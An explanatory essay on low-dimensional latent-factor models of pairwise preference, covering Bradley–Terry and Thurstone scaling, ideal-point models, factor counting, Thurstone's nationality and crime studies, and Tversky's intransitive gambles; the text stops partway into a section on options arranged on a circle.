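# Low-dimensional structure in human preferences: do a few latent factors drive pairwise choices?

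## What it means for a few factors to drive choices

A pairwise comparison is a judgement in which someone picks one of two options, such as two job candidates, two films, two gambles or two answers from a chatbot. Psychologists have built scales from such judgements since at least the 1920s, partly because people find it easier to pick a winner than to score each option. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have since taken up the method. Their models usually assume that a small number of latent factors accounts for the choices. A latent factor is an unobserved quantity, inferred from choices, that varies between options and that people give weight to. The assumption underlies early psychological scaling, the recommender systems that suggest films and products, and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training.

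### From one choice to a utility

Suppose someone has to choose between two flats, A and B. The simplest model gives each flat a utility, a number standing for how much the person values it, and lets the chance of picking A depend on the gap between the two numbers. In the form that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the chance is a logistic function of that gap:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}$$

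If two options have equal utility, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the option with higher utility a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Louis Thurstone's older law of comparative judgement uses the normal curve instead of the logistic, but this hardly matters in practice. Revelle's textbook chapter *A Theory of Data* plots the two curves together, and after rescaling they almost coincide. The formula uses only the gap between utilities, so adding ten to every utility changes no prediction, and the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

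Even this model can be wrong about a set of choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the exact condition for it to hold, which is that each option has a positive number such that the odds of A over B equal A's number divided by B's. Odds then multiply along a chain, so if A beats B two to one and B beats C two to one, A must beat C four to one, or 80 per cent of the time. Where real choices break this rule, the fitting procedure still returns the closest Bradley–Terry approximation, without indicating the misfit, and weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data. Two researchers studying the same people and options can therefore arrive at different utilities if they collect different pairs.

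### Weighted sums and ideal points

The general factor model opens up the utility itself. Person $i$ gives option $j$ the utility

$$u(i,j) = \sum_{k} w(i,k)\,x(j,k)$$

where $x(j,k)$ is how much of factor $k$ the option has and $w(i,k)$ is the weight that the person puts on that factor. If the factors are light and quiet, a person with weights 3 and 1 cares three times as much about a unit of light as about a unit of quiet. The psychologist Ledyard Tucker was an early advocate: Tucker (1960), in *Dimensions of Preference*, offered a multidimensional model as a parsimonious description that still left room for varied individual preferences.

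In a weighted sum, more of a factor is always better for a given person, or always worse. That seems reasonable for light, but it fails for sugar in coffee and for the number of children someone would like to have, which *A Theory of Data* uses as an example, with options from none to five. A weighted sum over the single factor "number of children" cannot represent a person whose favourite is two, because utility either rises all the way to five or falls all the way from none. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed the ideal-point model, also called unfolding, which is now the standard alternative. In this model, each person has a position in the same space as the options and prefers whichever option is nearer to it.

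Under this model, the order in which a person ranks options can reveal something about the spacing between them. Suppose a person ranks family sizes 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, 0. Preferring five children to none puts the ideal point above the midpoint between 0 and 5, and preferring two to three puts it below the midpoint between 2 and 3. The first midpoint must therefore be lower than the second, which is possible only if the psychological distance from no children to two exceeds the distance from three to five.

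The two models are close relatives. Write $p$ for the ideal point and let utility be minus the squared distance:

$$-\lVert x-p\rVert^2 = 2\,p\cdot x-\lVert x\rVert^2-\lVert p\rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every option, so it cancels in any comparison. The rest is a weighted sum of the coordinates, with weights $2p$, and one extra factor, $-\lVert x\rVert^2$, which has the same weight for everybody. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, use a version of this expansion to estimate ideal points from choices, and put the squared distances into the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for error. Conversely, Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, note that the weighted sum is a special case of the ideal-point model. It arises when the ideal point is so far away that being nearer to it just means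 being further in its direction.

The number of dimensions therefore depends on the model, since preferences that fit one dimension of ideal points can require two factors in a weighted sum. In their basic form, both models also rule out interactions between features. Xu and Davenport give the example of a shoe buyer who wants one material at $50 and a different one at $200. Ordinary distance cannot represent this, so they estimate a distance that lets features interact.

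### Three claims that sound alike

"Few factors" can mean that each person chooses by a few criteria (the within-person claim), that people's preferences differ from one another along a few axes (the between-person claim), or that a few numbers per option can summarise a group's combined choices (the pooled claim). Psychologists noticed early that a claim about individuals can hold without the corresponding claim about groups, and vice versa. Tucker (1960) drew this distinction in the title *Intra-Individual and Inter-Individual Multidimensionality*.

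An invented example shows how much they can differ. Ana, Ben and Chi each judge four flats on six criteria, giving every criterion a weight of one.

| Flat | Light | Quiet | Size | Commute | Kitchen | Storage | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Chi's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
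| D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The rank of a table of people by options is the number of independent patterns in it. The three utility columns are identical, so the rank here is one. A single factor with the values 9, 7, 6 and 5, and a weight of one for everybody, reproduces all twelve utilities. Subtracting each flat's average leaves only zeros because Ana, Ben and Chi have the same utilities, even though each of them uses six criteria. No number of comparisons among these four flats could reveal the six criteria, because four utilities contain only three independent differences, too few to determine six weights. To find out how many criteria Ana uses, a researcher would have to vary the flats' attributes and observe how her choices change.

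Suppose the same flats are judged by three different people. Ana cares only about light, Ben only about quiet and Chi only about size. Each uses a single criterion, but the table of utilities now has rank three, the maximum for three people. If a thousand people each used a criterion no one else used, the within-person claim would still hold, because one factor would drive each person's choices, but the between-person claim would fail, because no small set of factors would account for everyone's choices.

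The same trio also breaks the pooled claim in its usual form, one number per option. Leaving out flat D, Ana ranks A, B, C; Ben ranks B, C, A; Chi ranks C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of utilities can put A above B, B above C and C above A. (A single person can produce such a cycle too, and psychologists then speak of intransitive choices.)

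Pooled choices can also look simple when individual preferences vary widely. If 120 people each hold a different one of the 120 possible rankings of five flats, they split 60 to 60 on every pair. Assigning all five flats the same utility then reproduces the group's choices exactly, even though no two people share a ranking. Tucker and Messick (1963) warned in *An Individual Differences Model for Multidimensional Scaling* that results for the average person may not describe any individual very accurately.

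Researchers disagree about whether a factor that distinguishes people from one another also has a causal role within any one person. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom restates a conclusion that he and two colleagues had reached about standard psychometric models: differences between people in a latent variable may cause differences in their test scores, while the variable has no causal role within an individual. He is replying to Weinberger, who holds that a latent variable must be a cause within a person if it is a cause at all. For choice data, it is safer to treat a factor analysis of many people's choices only as evidence about how those people differ. Showing how one person decides requires repeated choices by that person over options with varied attributes.

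### How many rankings a few dimensions allow

The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes that the ideal-point model fits every set of rankings if the space has enough dimensions. The model therefore rules out nothing unless the number of dimensions is limited. With few dimensions, it rules out many sets of rankings, and it is possible to count how many.

Five options have $5\times4\times3\times2\times1=120$ possible rankings. If the options lie on a line, a person at the far left ranks them from left to right. As the person moves right, the ranking changes only at the midpoint between two options, where those two swap places. Five options make ten pairs, each with a midpoint. If no two midpoints coincide, they divide the line into eleven stretches, each with its own ranking, and eleven is the maximum. *Ranking patterns of the unfolding model and arrangements*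 gives the general formula for this maximum as $\binom{m}{2}+1$ for $m$ options. If the options are equally spaced, some midpoints coincide and the number of rankings drops to eight, the smallest possible for five options according to Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$*.

In a plane, the midpoint between two options becomes a line, the perpendicular bisector, with people who prefer one option on one side and people who prefer the other across from them. All the bisectors together cut the plane into regions, one for each possible ranking. In 1977 I. J. Good and Nicolaus Tideman found the maximum for any number of options and dimensions, a theorem that Carbonero and colleagues take as their starting point. It uses the unsigned Stirling numbers of the first kind. Write $c(n,k)$ for the one that counts the ways of permuting $n$ things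 in exactly $k$ cycles. With $n$ options and $d$ dimensions, the largest possible number of rankings is

$$\sum_{k=n-d}^{n} c(n,k)$$

For five options, the Stirling numbers from five cycles down to one are 1, 10, 35, 50 and 24, and their running totals are 1, 11, 46, 96 and 120.

The totals follow from a recursion in Jamieson and Nowak. Four options in a plane allow 18 rankings. A fifth option adds four new bisectors. The existing lines cut each new bisector into seven pieces, and each piece splits one region in two, which gives $18+4\times7=46$ rankings.

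Weighted sums allow even fewer rankings than ideal points do. They yield only the rankings whose regions extend to infinity, because a weighted sum is equivalent to an ideal point infinitely far away. *Application of arrangement theory to unfolding models* (Kamiya, Takemura and Tokushige, 2010) also gives a formula for the number of bounded regions. Subtracting that number from the total number of regions gives the number of rankings that weighted sums can produce.

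| Dimensions | Rankings of five options, ideal-point model | Rankings of five options, weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2 |
| 2 | 46 | 20 |
| 3 | 96 | 72 |
| 4 | 120 | 120 |

In the ideal-point model, $n-1$ dimensions are enough to allow every ranking of $n$ options, so four dimensions exclude no rankings of five options. With the number of dimensions fixed, the model excludes a much larger share of rankings when there are more options. Ten options have 3,628,800 rankings, and the model allows at most 46 of them in one dimension, 916 in two and 10,366 in three. The three-dimensional maximum is less than a third of one per cent of all the rankings.

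Data can therefore refute the assumption, sometimes with only a few people. When three options lie on a line, the middle one is never anybody's last choice, since one of the ends is always further away. Ana, Ben and Chi, with their separate criteria, put C, A and B last respectively, so their rankings cannot all fit on one line. Bogomolnaia and Laslier showed more generally that if $k$ people's rankings of $k$ options are successive shifts of one another, the rankings do not fit into $k-2$ or fewer dimensions. Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022) build on this result in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, proving that almost all collections of rankings can fail to fit when there are few dimensions relative to people and options. In some cases, even the best approximation to a new ranking reverses at least 7 per cent of pairs on average.

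Those results assume that every ranking is equally likely, and Thorburn and colleagues acknowledge that in practice some will be more probable than others. This is a large concession, because the low-dimensional assumption is that real rankings are concentrated in a small part of the space. The results show that this assumption could be false, but not whether it is false for people's actual preferences.

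### Counting factors in real data

One way to count factors is to multiply the people-by-options table by its transpose and compute the eigenvalues of the product. Tucker and Messick did this with tables of judgements of how different two things are. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the table's total sum of squares one independent pattern accounts for. Keeping only the patterns with the $r$ largest eigenvalues gives the rank-$r$ table with the least squared error. In the example where Ana, Ben and Chi agree on everything, the eigenvalues are 573, 0 and 0.

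In real data, random error makes every eigenvalue positive, so the researcher sorts them by size and looks for the point where a steep drop gives way to a gentle slope. Two people can disagree about where that point is. If the researcher has not first subtracted each option's average from the table, the largest eigenvalue may reflect little more than what everyone agrees on, such as the popularity of a famous film. A large value then supports the pooled claim much more than the between-person one.

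The second method is to test how well a model predicts choices that were not used to fit it. Adding factors never worsens the best fit to the choices used in fitting, so a good fit to those choices proves little. *LORE* (Anand, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from judgements of similarity ("is A more like B or more like C?"), where an arrangement in ten dimensions may satisfy every judgement even though the underlying perception has only two. Researchers usually set some choices aside, fit the model with one factor, then two, then three, and record held-out accuracy, the share of the set-aside choices that each version predicts correctly. A real factor should raise this accuracy, while a spurious one leaves it flat or lowers it. *LORE* instead penalises rank during fitting, so the fitting procedure itself determines the number of dimensions. On three crowdsourced data sets,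 this method reached a lower rank than its competitors at comparable accuracy.

Held-out accuracy can level off before a model includes every real factor. With too few choices per person, a weak factor can't be estimated well enough to improve predictions, but a larger data set might reveal it. Dimensionality, in the sense of the number of factors a model needs to reproduce or predict the choices, therefore depends on both the people and the amount of data.

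People's inconsistency also limits how well any model can predict their choices. Suppose a person picks the better-liked option of every pair nine times in ten. Faced with the same pair twice, that person gives the same answer 82 per cent of the time ($0.9^2+0.1^2$), and no model can predict more than 90 per cent of the choices on average. A model that predicts 88 per cent has therefore captured nearly everything predictable, while one that predicts 70 per cent may be missing factors. Without repeated questions, it is hard to tell missing factors from inconsistency. Repetition does not fully solve this, because a single person may give the same mistaken answer each time, as Jamieson and Nowak point out. The limit is lower for models of pooled choices, which cannot distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in one person.

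Jamieson and Nowak also arranged 100 audio signals in space to match human judgements of their similarity as closely as possible. The arrangement contradicted 23 per cent of the comparisons implied by those judgements in two dimensions and 21 per cent in three, so the third dimension improved the fit very little. No judgements were repeated, so we cannot tell whether the remaining contradictions come from many small dimensions or from careless listening.

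### Why the factors have no names

Even if we find that two factors drive the choices, we can't tell from the choices alone what those factors are. Take the person with a weight of 3 on light and 1 on quiet. Flat A, with light 3 and quiet 1, has a utility of 10, and flat B, with light 1 and quiet 3, has a utility of 6. Now describe the flats by two other factors, the sum of light and quiet and light minus quiet. Flat A scores 4 and 2, and flat B scores 4 and −2. If the person's weights on these factors are 2 and 1, the utilities are again $2\times4+1\times2=10$ and $2\times4-1\times2=6$. The two descriptions give every flat the same utility, so they predict the same choice between any two flats.

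Tucker and Messick state the general rule that if we transform the people's weights by any invertible matrix and the options' values by its inverse, their product stays the same. The data constrain only that product. Psychologists call this freedom "rotation", although for weighted sums it also includes stretching and skewing. In the ideal-point model, where distances matter, it covers turning, reflecting and shifting the whole space. In an example from *A Theory of Data*, a scaling program uses the distances between nine American cities to recover a two-dimensional map. All the distances on the map are correct, but east and west are swapped, as are north and south.

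Researchers who want to name the factors need an additional criterion for choosing the axes. They may rotate the axes until each option loads on as few of them as possible, known as simple structure, or until an axis lines up with an outside measure such as a personality score. Both procedures are sensible and can produce useful names. But calling the first factor "light" is an interpretation, unlike the claim that two factors suffice, which is about predictions.

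### Fewer questions per person

Much of the assumption's appeal is that it leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. A thousand people and 500 options make a table of 500,000 utilities. With five factors, the whole table can be calculated from 7,500 numbers, five for each person and five for each option. Each new person adds five unknowns instead of 500. Personalised reward models, which score chatbot answers differently for different users, depend on this reduction because few users will answer hundreds of questions about their tastes.

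Jamieson and Nowak calculate how many comparisons low-dimensional structure can save. Each answer to a pairwise question can at best halve the number of rankings still possible, so finding one person's ranking of 100 options takes at least 525 questions if nothing is assumed about its structure. If the options have known positions in a plane, only about 12 million rankings are possible and the minimum falls to 24. Their procedure skips any pair whose result follows from earlier answers. In simulations with 100 options, it never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions.

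That result depends on two conditions. The positions of the options must be known beforehand, which usually means they have already been estimated from many other people's choices. The questions must also be chosen based on earlier answers. If pairs are picked at random, finding the exact ranking takes nearly all 4,950 of them, although an approximate ranking would take fewer.

On the audio signals, where the positions and answers were both inexact, a more error-tolerant version of the procedure requested 14.5 per cent of the comparisons in two dimensions and got 31 per cent of all pairs wrong. The same two-dimensional map got 23 per cent wrong even with every judgement. Most of the error therefore came from the map and the listeners, and asking more questions would not have removed it.

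## One scale for a whole group: Thurstone's 1928 study of nationality preferences

An early and influential test of the pooled claim used choices that seem unlikely to fit a single scale. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928), Thurstone gave 239 undergraduates at the University of Chicago a list of 21 nationalities and races arranged in pairs. In each pair, the students had to underline the one they would rather associate with, guessing if they could not decide. The list included all 210 possible pairs and repeated 21 of them.

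Thurstone wanted a severe test of a method that psychologists had used on lifted weights and shades of grey. The study measured prejudice, and he described the answers as saturated with it. He also did not narrow the group to students of similar backgrounds. Fifteen per cent of the students were Jewish, 64 per cent Protestant and 10 per cent Catholic, and at least 40 per cent of their parents and grandparents were born abroad. In *The Measurement of Value*, a later collection of his papers, he called the study his laboratory's transition from psychophysics to the measurement of attitudes.

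### The law of comparative judgment

The method rests on a theory of why people contradict themselves. When someone lifts the same two weights many times, the heavier one does not always feel heavier. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), supposed that each option produces a reaction that varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal curve around a typical value. The person picks whichever option happens to produce the stronger reaction at that moment. If the typical values are $S_1$ and $S_2$, the law is

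$$S_1-S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r_{12}\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the spreads of the two reactions and $r_{12}$ is the correlation between them. The remaining term, $x_{12}$, is the observed proportion of times option 1 wins, converted into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1.

In this form the law has too many unknowns, because every new pair brings a new correlation with it. Thurstone therefore listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. Case V, the simplest, assumes that all the spreads are equal and all the correlations zero. With the common spread as the unit of measurement, the square root becomes $\sqrt{2}$:

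$$S_1-S_2 = 1.4142\,x_{12}$$

In 1927 he recommended this equation only for "rather coarse scaling".

The nationality study needed another assumption, because the law describes one person who judges the same pair hundreds of times, and each student judged most pairs only once. Thurstone treated the 239 students' judgments as if one person had made them on 239 occasions, so that disagreement between students stood in for one person's inconsistency. In his 1927 paper, he had called this safe provided that the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices", but in 1928 he applied it to prejudice.

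### From proportions to a scale and back

Thurstone found that 89.8 per cent of the students preferred to associate with Americans rather than with English people. That proportion corresponds to a point 1.27 standard deviations above the middle of the normal curve, and multiplying by 1.4142 puts the two groups 1.80 units apart. This estimate uses only one of the 210 proportions, but Thurstone's procedure used many more by comparing how often students preferred each of two nationalities to the same other nationalities.

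For each nationality compared with both Germans and Swedes, Thurstone converted the two proportions into standard deviations and subtracted the Swedish value from the German one. He dropped proportions above 0.97 or below 0.03, where a few students can change the result a lot, leaving sixteen differences. Their average was 0.248, and multiplying it by 1.4142 gives the separation he reported, 0.3509. Dividing the separation by 1.4142 gives 0.248 again, which corresponds on the normal curve to a prediction that about 60 per cent of the students would choose Germans over Swedes.

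Thurstone found twenty such separations, one for each step down the order of popularity. He placed Americans, the most popular, at zero and added up the separations to place every other nationality below them. His assistant Annette McBroom did all the calculations. The finished scale spanned nearly six units.

Thurstone then used the 21 scale values to predict the proportion for each of the 210 pairs. The predictions differed from the observed proportions by 0.0299 on average, or about three percentage points. He compared this error with the average difference of 0.019 between the two proportions for each repeated pair, and judged that the method fitted "with surprising accuracy".

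This yardstick is slightly too large, because two measurements with independent errors differ from each other by more than either differs from the truth, by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ on average. The students' wavering alone would therefore produce an average error of about 0.013, less than half of what Thurstone found. So the single scale missed a little in these students' choices, but its twenty free numbers (the zero is arbitrary) reproduced 210 proportions, many of them lopsided, to within a few percentage points.

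The worst fit was for "Jew", with an average error of 0.06. Thurstone pointed out that 15 per cent of the students were Jewish and that prejudice against Jews was common among the other students. He suggested that opinion about Jews might therefore have had two peaks instead of one, or at least a wider spread than opinion about other groups. Either would violate the assumptions of Case V.

### What an average can hide

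A split in opinion does not always show up in this way. Suppose two camps have opposite tastes in three options, A, B and C. The larger camp, 60 per cent of the people, places the options one unit apart on a Case V scale, so 76 per cent of it prefer A to B, 76 per cent prefer B to C and 92 per cent prefer A to C. The smaller camp has the reverse scale. For the two camps together, the figures are 55, 55 and 58 per cent. A single Case V scale reproduces all three to within one percentage point, a better fit than Thurstone's. On that scale the public appears nearly indifferent, although both camps have strong preferences.

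This also undermines Thurstone's proposal to use the scale's range as a measure of tolerance, by which a group whose scale spanned three units instead of six would count as more "international". In the invented example, the range shrinks from two units in each camp to about a third of a unit in the pooled scale, although no one has become more tolerant.

Thurstone knew that pooling people was risky. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), he called it "a weak point in the argument", but defended it on the grounds that the predictions worked. In that earlier study, 266 Chicago students compared 19 offences in all 171 pairs and judged which of each pair was more serious. Thurstone let the spread differ from one offence to another. Seduction had a scale value of 2.273 and a spread of 0.438, and forgery had 1.562 and 0.613. The gap of 0.711, divided by the combined spread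 of 0.753, is 0.94 standard deviations, which predicts that 83 per cent would think seduction worse. The observed figure was 82 per cent. Other predictions missed by as much as 8 or 9 percentage points.

The scale even put the top two offences in the wrong order. In the direct comparison, 56 per cent of the students called homicide worse than rape, but the scale, which also drew on all the other comparisons, put rape first. Thurstone allowed that this might be due to unreliable data, and with 266 students, a 56 per cent majority is only just larger than chance would be likely to produce if opinion were evenly split.

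Coombs, who proposed the ideal-point model, scaled these offences again with a new group of American students in *Thurstone's Measurement of Social Values Revisited Forty Years Later* (1967). According to Trynes (1993), in *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons*, the two rankings largely agreed, but sex offences other than rape were now judged less serious relative to violence and property crime, and rape had dropped from first place to second. A later study suggests a larger change. Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the same pairs and definitions to 260 students and obtained scale values that correlated 0.51 with those of 1927. Stone called the similarity remarkable, but this means that the old values account for only about a quarter of the variance in the new ones, so a scale of this kind describes a particular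 group at a particular time.

A scale that fits a group's pooled choices may not describe its individual members. In *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, Borg (1988) had 80 students compare all pairs of ten offences and analysed the individual answers as well as the averages. The pooled data fitted a Thurstone scale very well, and the scale resembled Thurstone's and Coombs' earlier ones. Yet 69 per cent of the averaged data combined distinct subgroups of people, who sorted the offences into sets that they did not treat as comparable in seriousness. Borg concluded that the classic scales are a "population lawfulness". They therefore support the pooled claim but leave the within-person and between-person claims open. The same is true of the nationality scale, since Thurstone never reported whether any single student's 210 choices followed it.

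In *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, Thurstone (1929) argued that if the distances between options add up correctly, within the errors of measurement, this demonstrates that their scale values are one-dimensional. That conclusion is reasonable for the pooled values, but it doesn't show how many criteria produced them.

### How hard the test is to fail

A good fit can be weak evidence even for the pooled claim. Revelle's documentation for *thurstone*, a scaling function in the widely used statistics package psych, includes an example with 100 random rankings of five items. Case V fits them almost perfectly, "even though the data are meaningless", and Revelle suggests that a better test is needed.

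Random rankings, like the 120 different rankings of five flats, divide people almost evenly on every pair, so a scale with equal values fits. With 100 random rankings, the proportions typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.05. The function's index of fit, which is one minus the ratio of the squared errors to the squared proportions, is then 0.99. Thurstone's result is better than this because his proportions ranged widely, and a scale with equal values would have predicted them very badly.

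Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, supplied a proper significance test, which asks whether the errors are larger than sampling would produce. It converts each proportion $p$ into an angle, $\theta=\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, because the sampling error of the angle is nearly the same for every $p$. With $n$ judgements per pair, and angles in degrees, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\sum_{i<j}\frac{n\,(\theta^{\text{fitted}}_{ij}-\theta^{\text{observed}}_{ij})^2}{821}$$

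If the scale is right, this statistic should be close to its degrees of freedom, $(k-1)(k-2)/2$ for $k$ options. A much larger value is evidence against the scale. Mosteller applied the test to the 1948 American League baseball season, treating the eight teams as options and each game as a judgement. The statistic was 14.78 on 21 degrees of freedom, so the scale fit well.

In other baseball data the fit was usually too good. One explanation suggested to Mosteller was that the records mixed home and away games. A team that wins three quarters of its home games and one quarter of its away games will win close to half its games more reliably than a series of coin tosses will come up half heads, so the errors are smaller than expected under the test.

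The test also has little power in small studies. Mosteller worked through the case of three closely spaced options with 48 judgements per pair. If one true proportion differs from what the single scale implies by 0.125, say 62.5 per cent instead of 50, the test detects the difference only 16 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. By the same formula, with 239 judgements per pair the test would detect a difference of about 0.056 equally rarely. The test is sensitive to extra dimensions in principle, but it can miss a single option with an unusual spread if that option lies near the middle of the scale. Mosteller showed in another part of the *Remarks* that only the unusual option is then misplaced, so if opinion about Jews was merely more spread out than opinion about other groups, the rest of Thurstone's scale can stand.

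Bock (1958), in *Remarks on the Test of Significance for the Method of Paired Comparisons*, found a more basic fault in Mosteller's test. When people differ in their preferences and each of them judges every pair, the sampling errors in the proportions are correlated. A student who happens to like Germans raises the German share in all twenty comparisons that include Germans, and the fitted scale moves Germans up to match. The remaining errors are then too small, so the test tends to accept Case V when it is false. This bias matters here because Thurstone fitted one scale to a varied group.

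### Paintings and faces

Two online experiments show that a single scale can nevertheless fail such a test. Kattner and Gast (2022), in *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, asked 145 people which of two abstract paintings they liked better, for all 190 pairs of 20 paintings by four little-known artists. They dropped one participant who seemed to choose at random and fitted the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic relative of Case V, to everyone else's pooled choices. The misfit statistic was 164.4 on 171 degrees of freedom ($p=0.63$), so one number per painting was enough. The best-liked painting had 16.58 times the weight of the least-liked, so the model predicted that it would win 94 per cent of their direct comparisons. It won 137 of 144, or 95 per cent.

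Their test treats the proportions as independent, although every participant judged every pair, so Bock's objection applies to this good fit too. The objection also makes the same model's failure on faces more telling. With 196 people and photographs of ten young women and ten young men, the model was rejected (Kattner and Gast report a statistic of 225.3 on 171 degrees of freedom, $p=0.003$). A model with one extra term for the sex of the face fit better and was no longer clearly rejected ($p=0.08$).

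Separate scales for female and male participants fit even better, with $p=0.70$ for each. Smaller samples make misfit harder to detect, but that probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. If the original misfit had persisted within each sex, the two test statistics together should have exceeded their degrees of freedom by about 54, as the pooled statistic did. Instead, each was about ten below its degrees of freedom. Women and men ranked the faces in only slightly different orders, and women were more extreme about the faces they liked most and least. This fairly mild disagreement was enough to make a single scale fit the face choices poorly, whereas the much sharper disagreement in the invented example above would be almost undetectable.

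## Choices that no single scale can fit: Tversky's gambles and the effects of context

A single scale can fail to fit one person's choices, as well as those of a mixed group. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky asked whether, and under what conditions, he could reliably produce cycles, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. He did not try to measure how common cycles are in everyday life.

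### Five gambles, twenty times each

People often contradict themselves, so a cycle in three answers may be an accident. Tversky therefore asked each question many times and counted A as preferred to B only if the person chose A more than half the time. Preferences defined in this way contain no cycles if they obey weak stochastic transitivity:

$$\text{if } P(A,B)\ge\tfrac12 \text{ and } P(B,C)\ge\tfrac12, \text{ then } P(A,C)\ge\tfrac12$$

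Here $P(A,B)$ is the chance of choosing A over B. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires $P(A,C)$ to be at least the larger of $P(A,B)$ and $P(B,C)$. The Bradley–Terry model implies both conditions, because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. If someone violates even the weak condition, no utility scale can rank the more often chosen option higher in every pair.

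Tversky used five gambles, each with one prize and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed one gamble, with the prize written as a number and the chance of winning drawn as the black part of a disc. This made small differences in prize easier to judge than small differences in chance. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the table, and the better chance when they were far apart.

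Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, where they saw the four neighbouring pairs and the extreme pair, a and e, three times each. Tversky invited back the eight who mostly took the larger prize in at least three of the neighbouring pairs but mostly chose e over a. Over five weekly sessions, they chose from every pair of gambles twenty times. Other gambles mixed in among the five made earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of each session, the students played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

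Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity. Participant 1, for example, chose a over c 70 per cent of the time, c over e 60 per cent, and e over a 85 per cent. All the violations were in the direction Tversky had predicted, and five of the six students' violations were significant by his statistical test. The screening does not account for these cycles, since they had to appear again in new choices, but because of it the results are weak evidence of how often other people choose in cycles.

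The students had not noticed that their choices were intransitive. In interviews afterwards, most said that people are and should be transitive, and some found it hard to believe that their own choices had not been.

### A rule with two criteria

Tversky explained these choices with a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. A person using this rule first compares the chances of winning. If they differ by more than some threshold, the person takes the gamble with the better chance. Otherwise the person treats the chances as equal and takes the gamble with the larger prize.

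Suppose the threshold is 2/24, and consider gambles a, c and e. The chances of winning a and c differ by 2/24, which does not exceed the threshold, so the person chooses a for its larger prize ($5.00 against $4.50). For the same reason, the person chooses c over e ($4.50 against $4.00). But the chances of winning a and e differ by 4/24, so the person chooses e for its better chance of winning. Participant 1 produced this cycle, choosing a over c, c over e and e over a. One student described his own choices similarly, saying that he went for the payoff when the difference in probability was small and for the probability when it was big.

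Changing the gambles further supported this account. Tversky ran 36 other students through a session like the preliminary one, but with three sets of gambles. With the original set, 13 met the criterion for a likely cycle. When he doubled the steps in probability, making them harder to ignore, only 6 did. When he cut the steps in prize from 25 cents to 10, making the larger prize less tempting, 8 did.

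In another experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky picked 15 of the 36 students, all of whom seemed to follow the rule, and designed applicant profiles around each student's apparent threshold for ignoring a difference in ability. About 31 per cent of the triples they judged formed cycles, compared with 20 per cent implied by the best-fitting transitive probabilities and 30 per cent implied by the rule. Applicants with higher ability always scored lower on both other attributes, so those two worked as one criterion.

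A cycle can arise even when a person uses all the information about both gambles. Tversky also considered a more general model, the additive difference model, in which a person compares two options attribute by attribute, turns each difference into an advantage for one option, and adds up the advantages. Suppose that a prize advantage of $n$ steps in the table counts for $3n$, while a chance advantage of $n$ steps counts for $n^2$. For gambles two steps apart, the prize advantage is 6 and the chance advantage is 4, so the person prefers a to c and c to e. For gambles four steps apart, the prize advantage is 12 and the chance advantage is 16, so the person prefers e to a, which completes the cycle.

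Tversky proved that the additive difference model never produces cycles when options have only one attribute. With two attributes, it rules out cycles only if the same curve, apart from a change of units, converts differences into advantages on both. With three or more, every curve must be a straight line, and the model then reduces to a sum of separate values for each attribute. We should therefore expect cycles from people who compare options on a few attributes and don't weigh differences in proportion to their size.

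Cycles therefore refute a single scale but not the within-person claim that one person's choices rest on few criteria, because someone who follows the threshold rule uses only two. But the experiment did not test how many criteria people use, because the gambles differed in only two respects and Tversky displayed them in a way meant to make everyone think in the same terms. He acknowledged that some people might instead have thought about a gamble's expected value, variance and skewness.

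### Options on a circle

Pukdee and colleagues list transitivity among the well-known limitations of the Bradley–Terry model, and cite several methods that try to get round it. A simple way to do so is to give each option two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and to replace the gap in utility with a different combination:

$$P(A,B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x_Ay_B-y_Ax_B)}}$$

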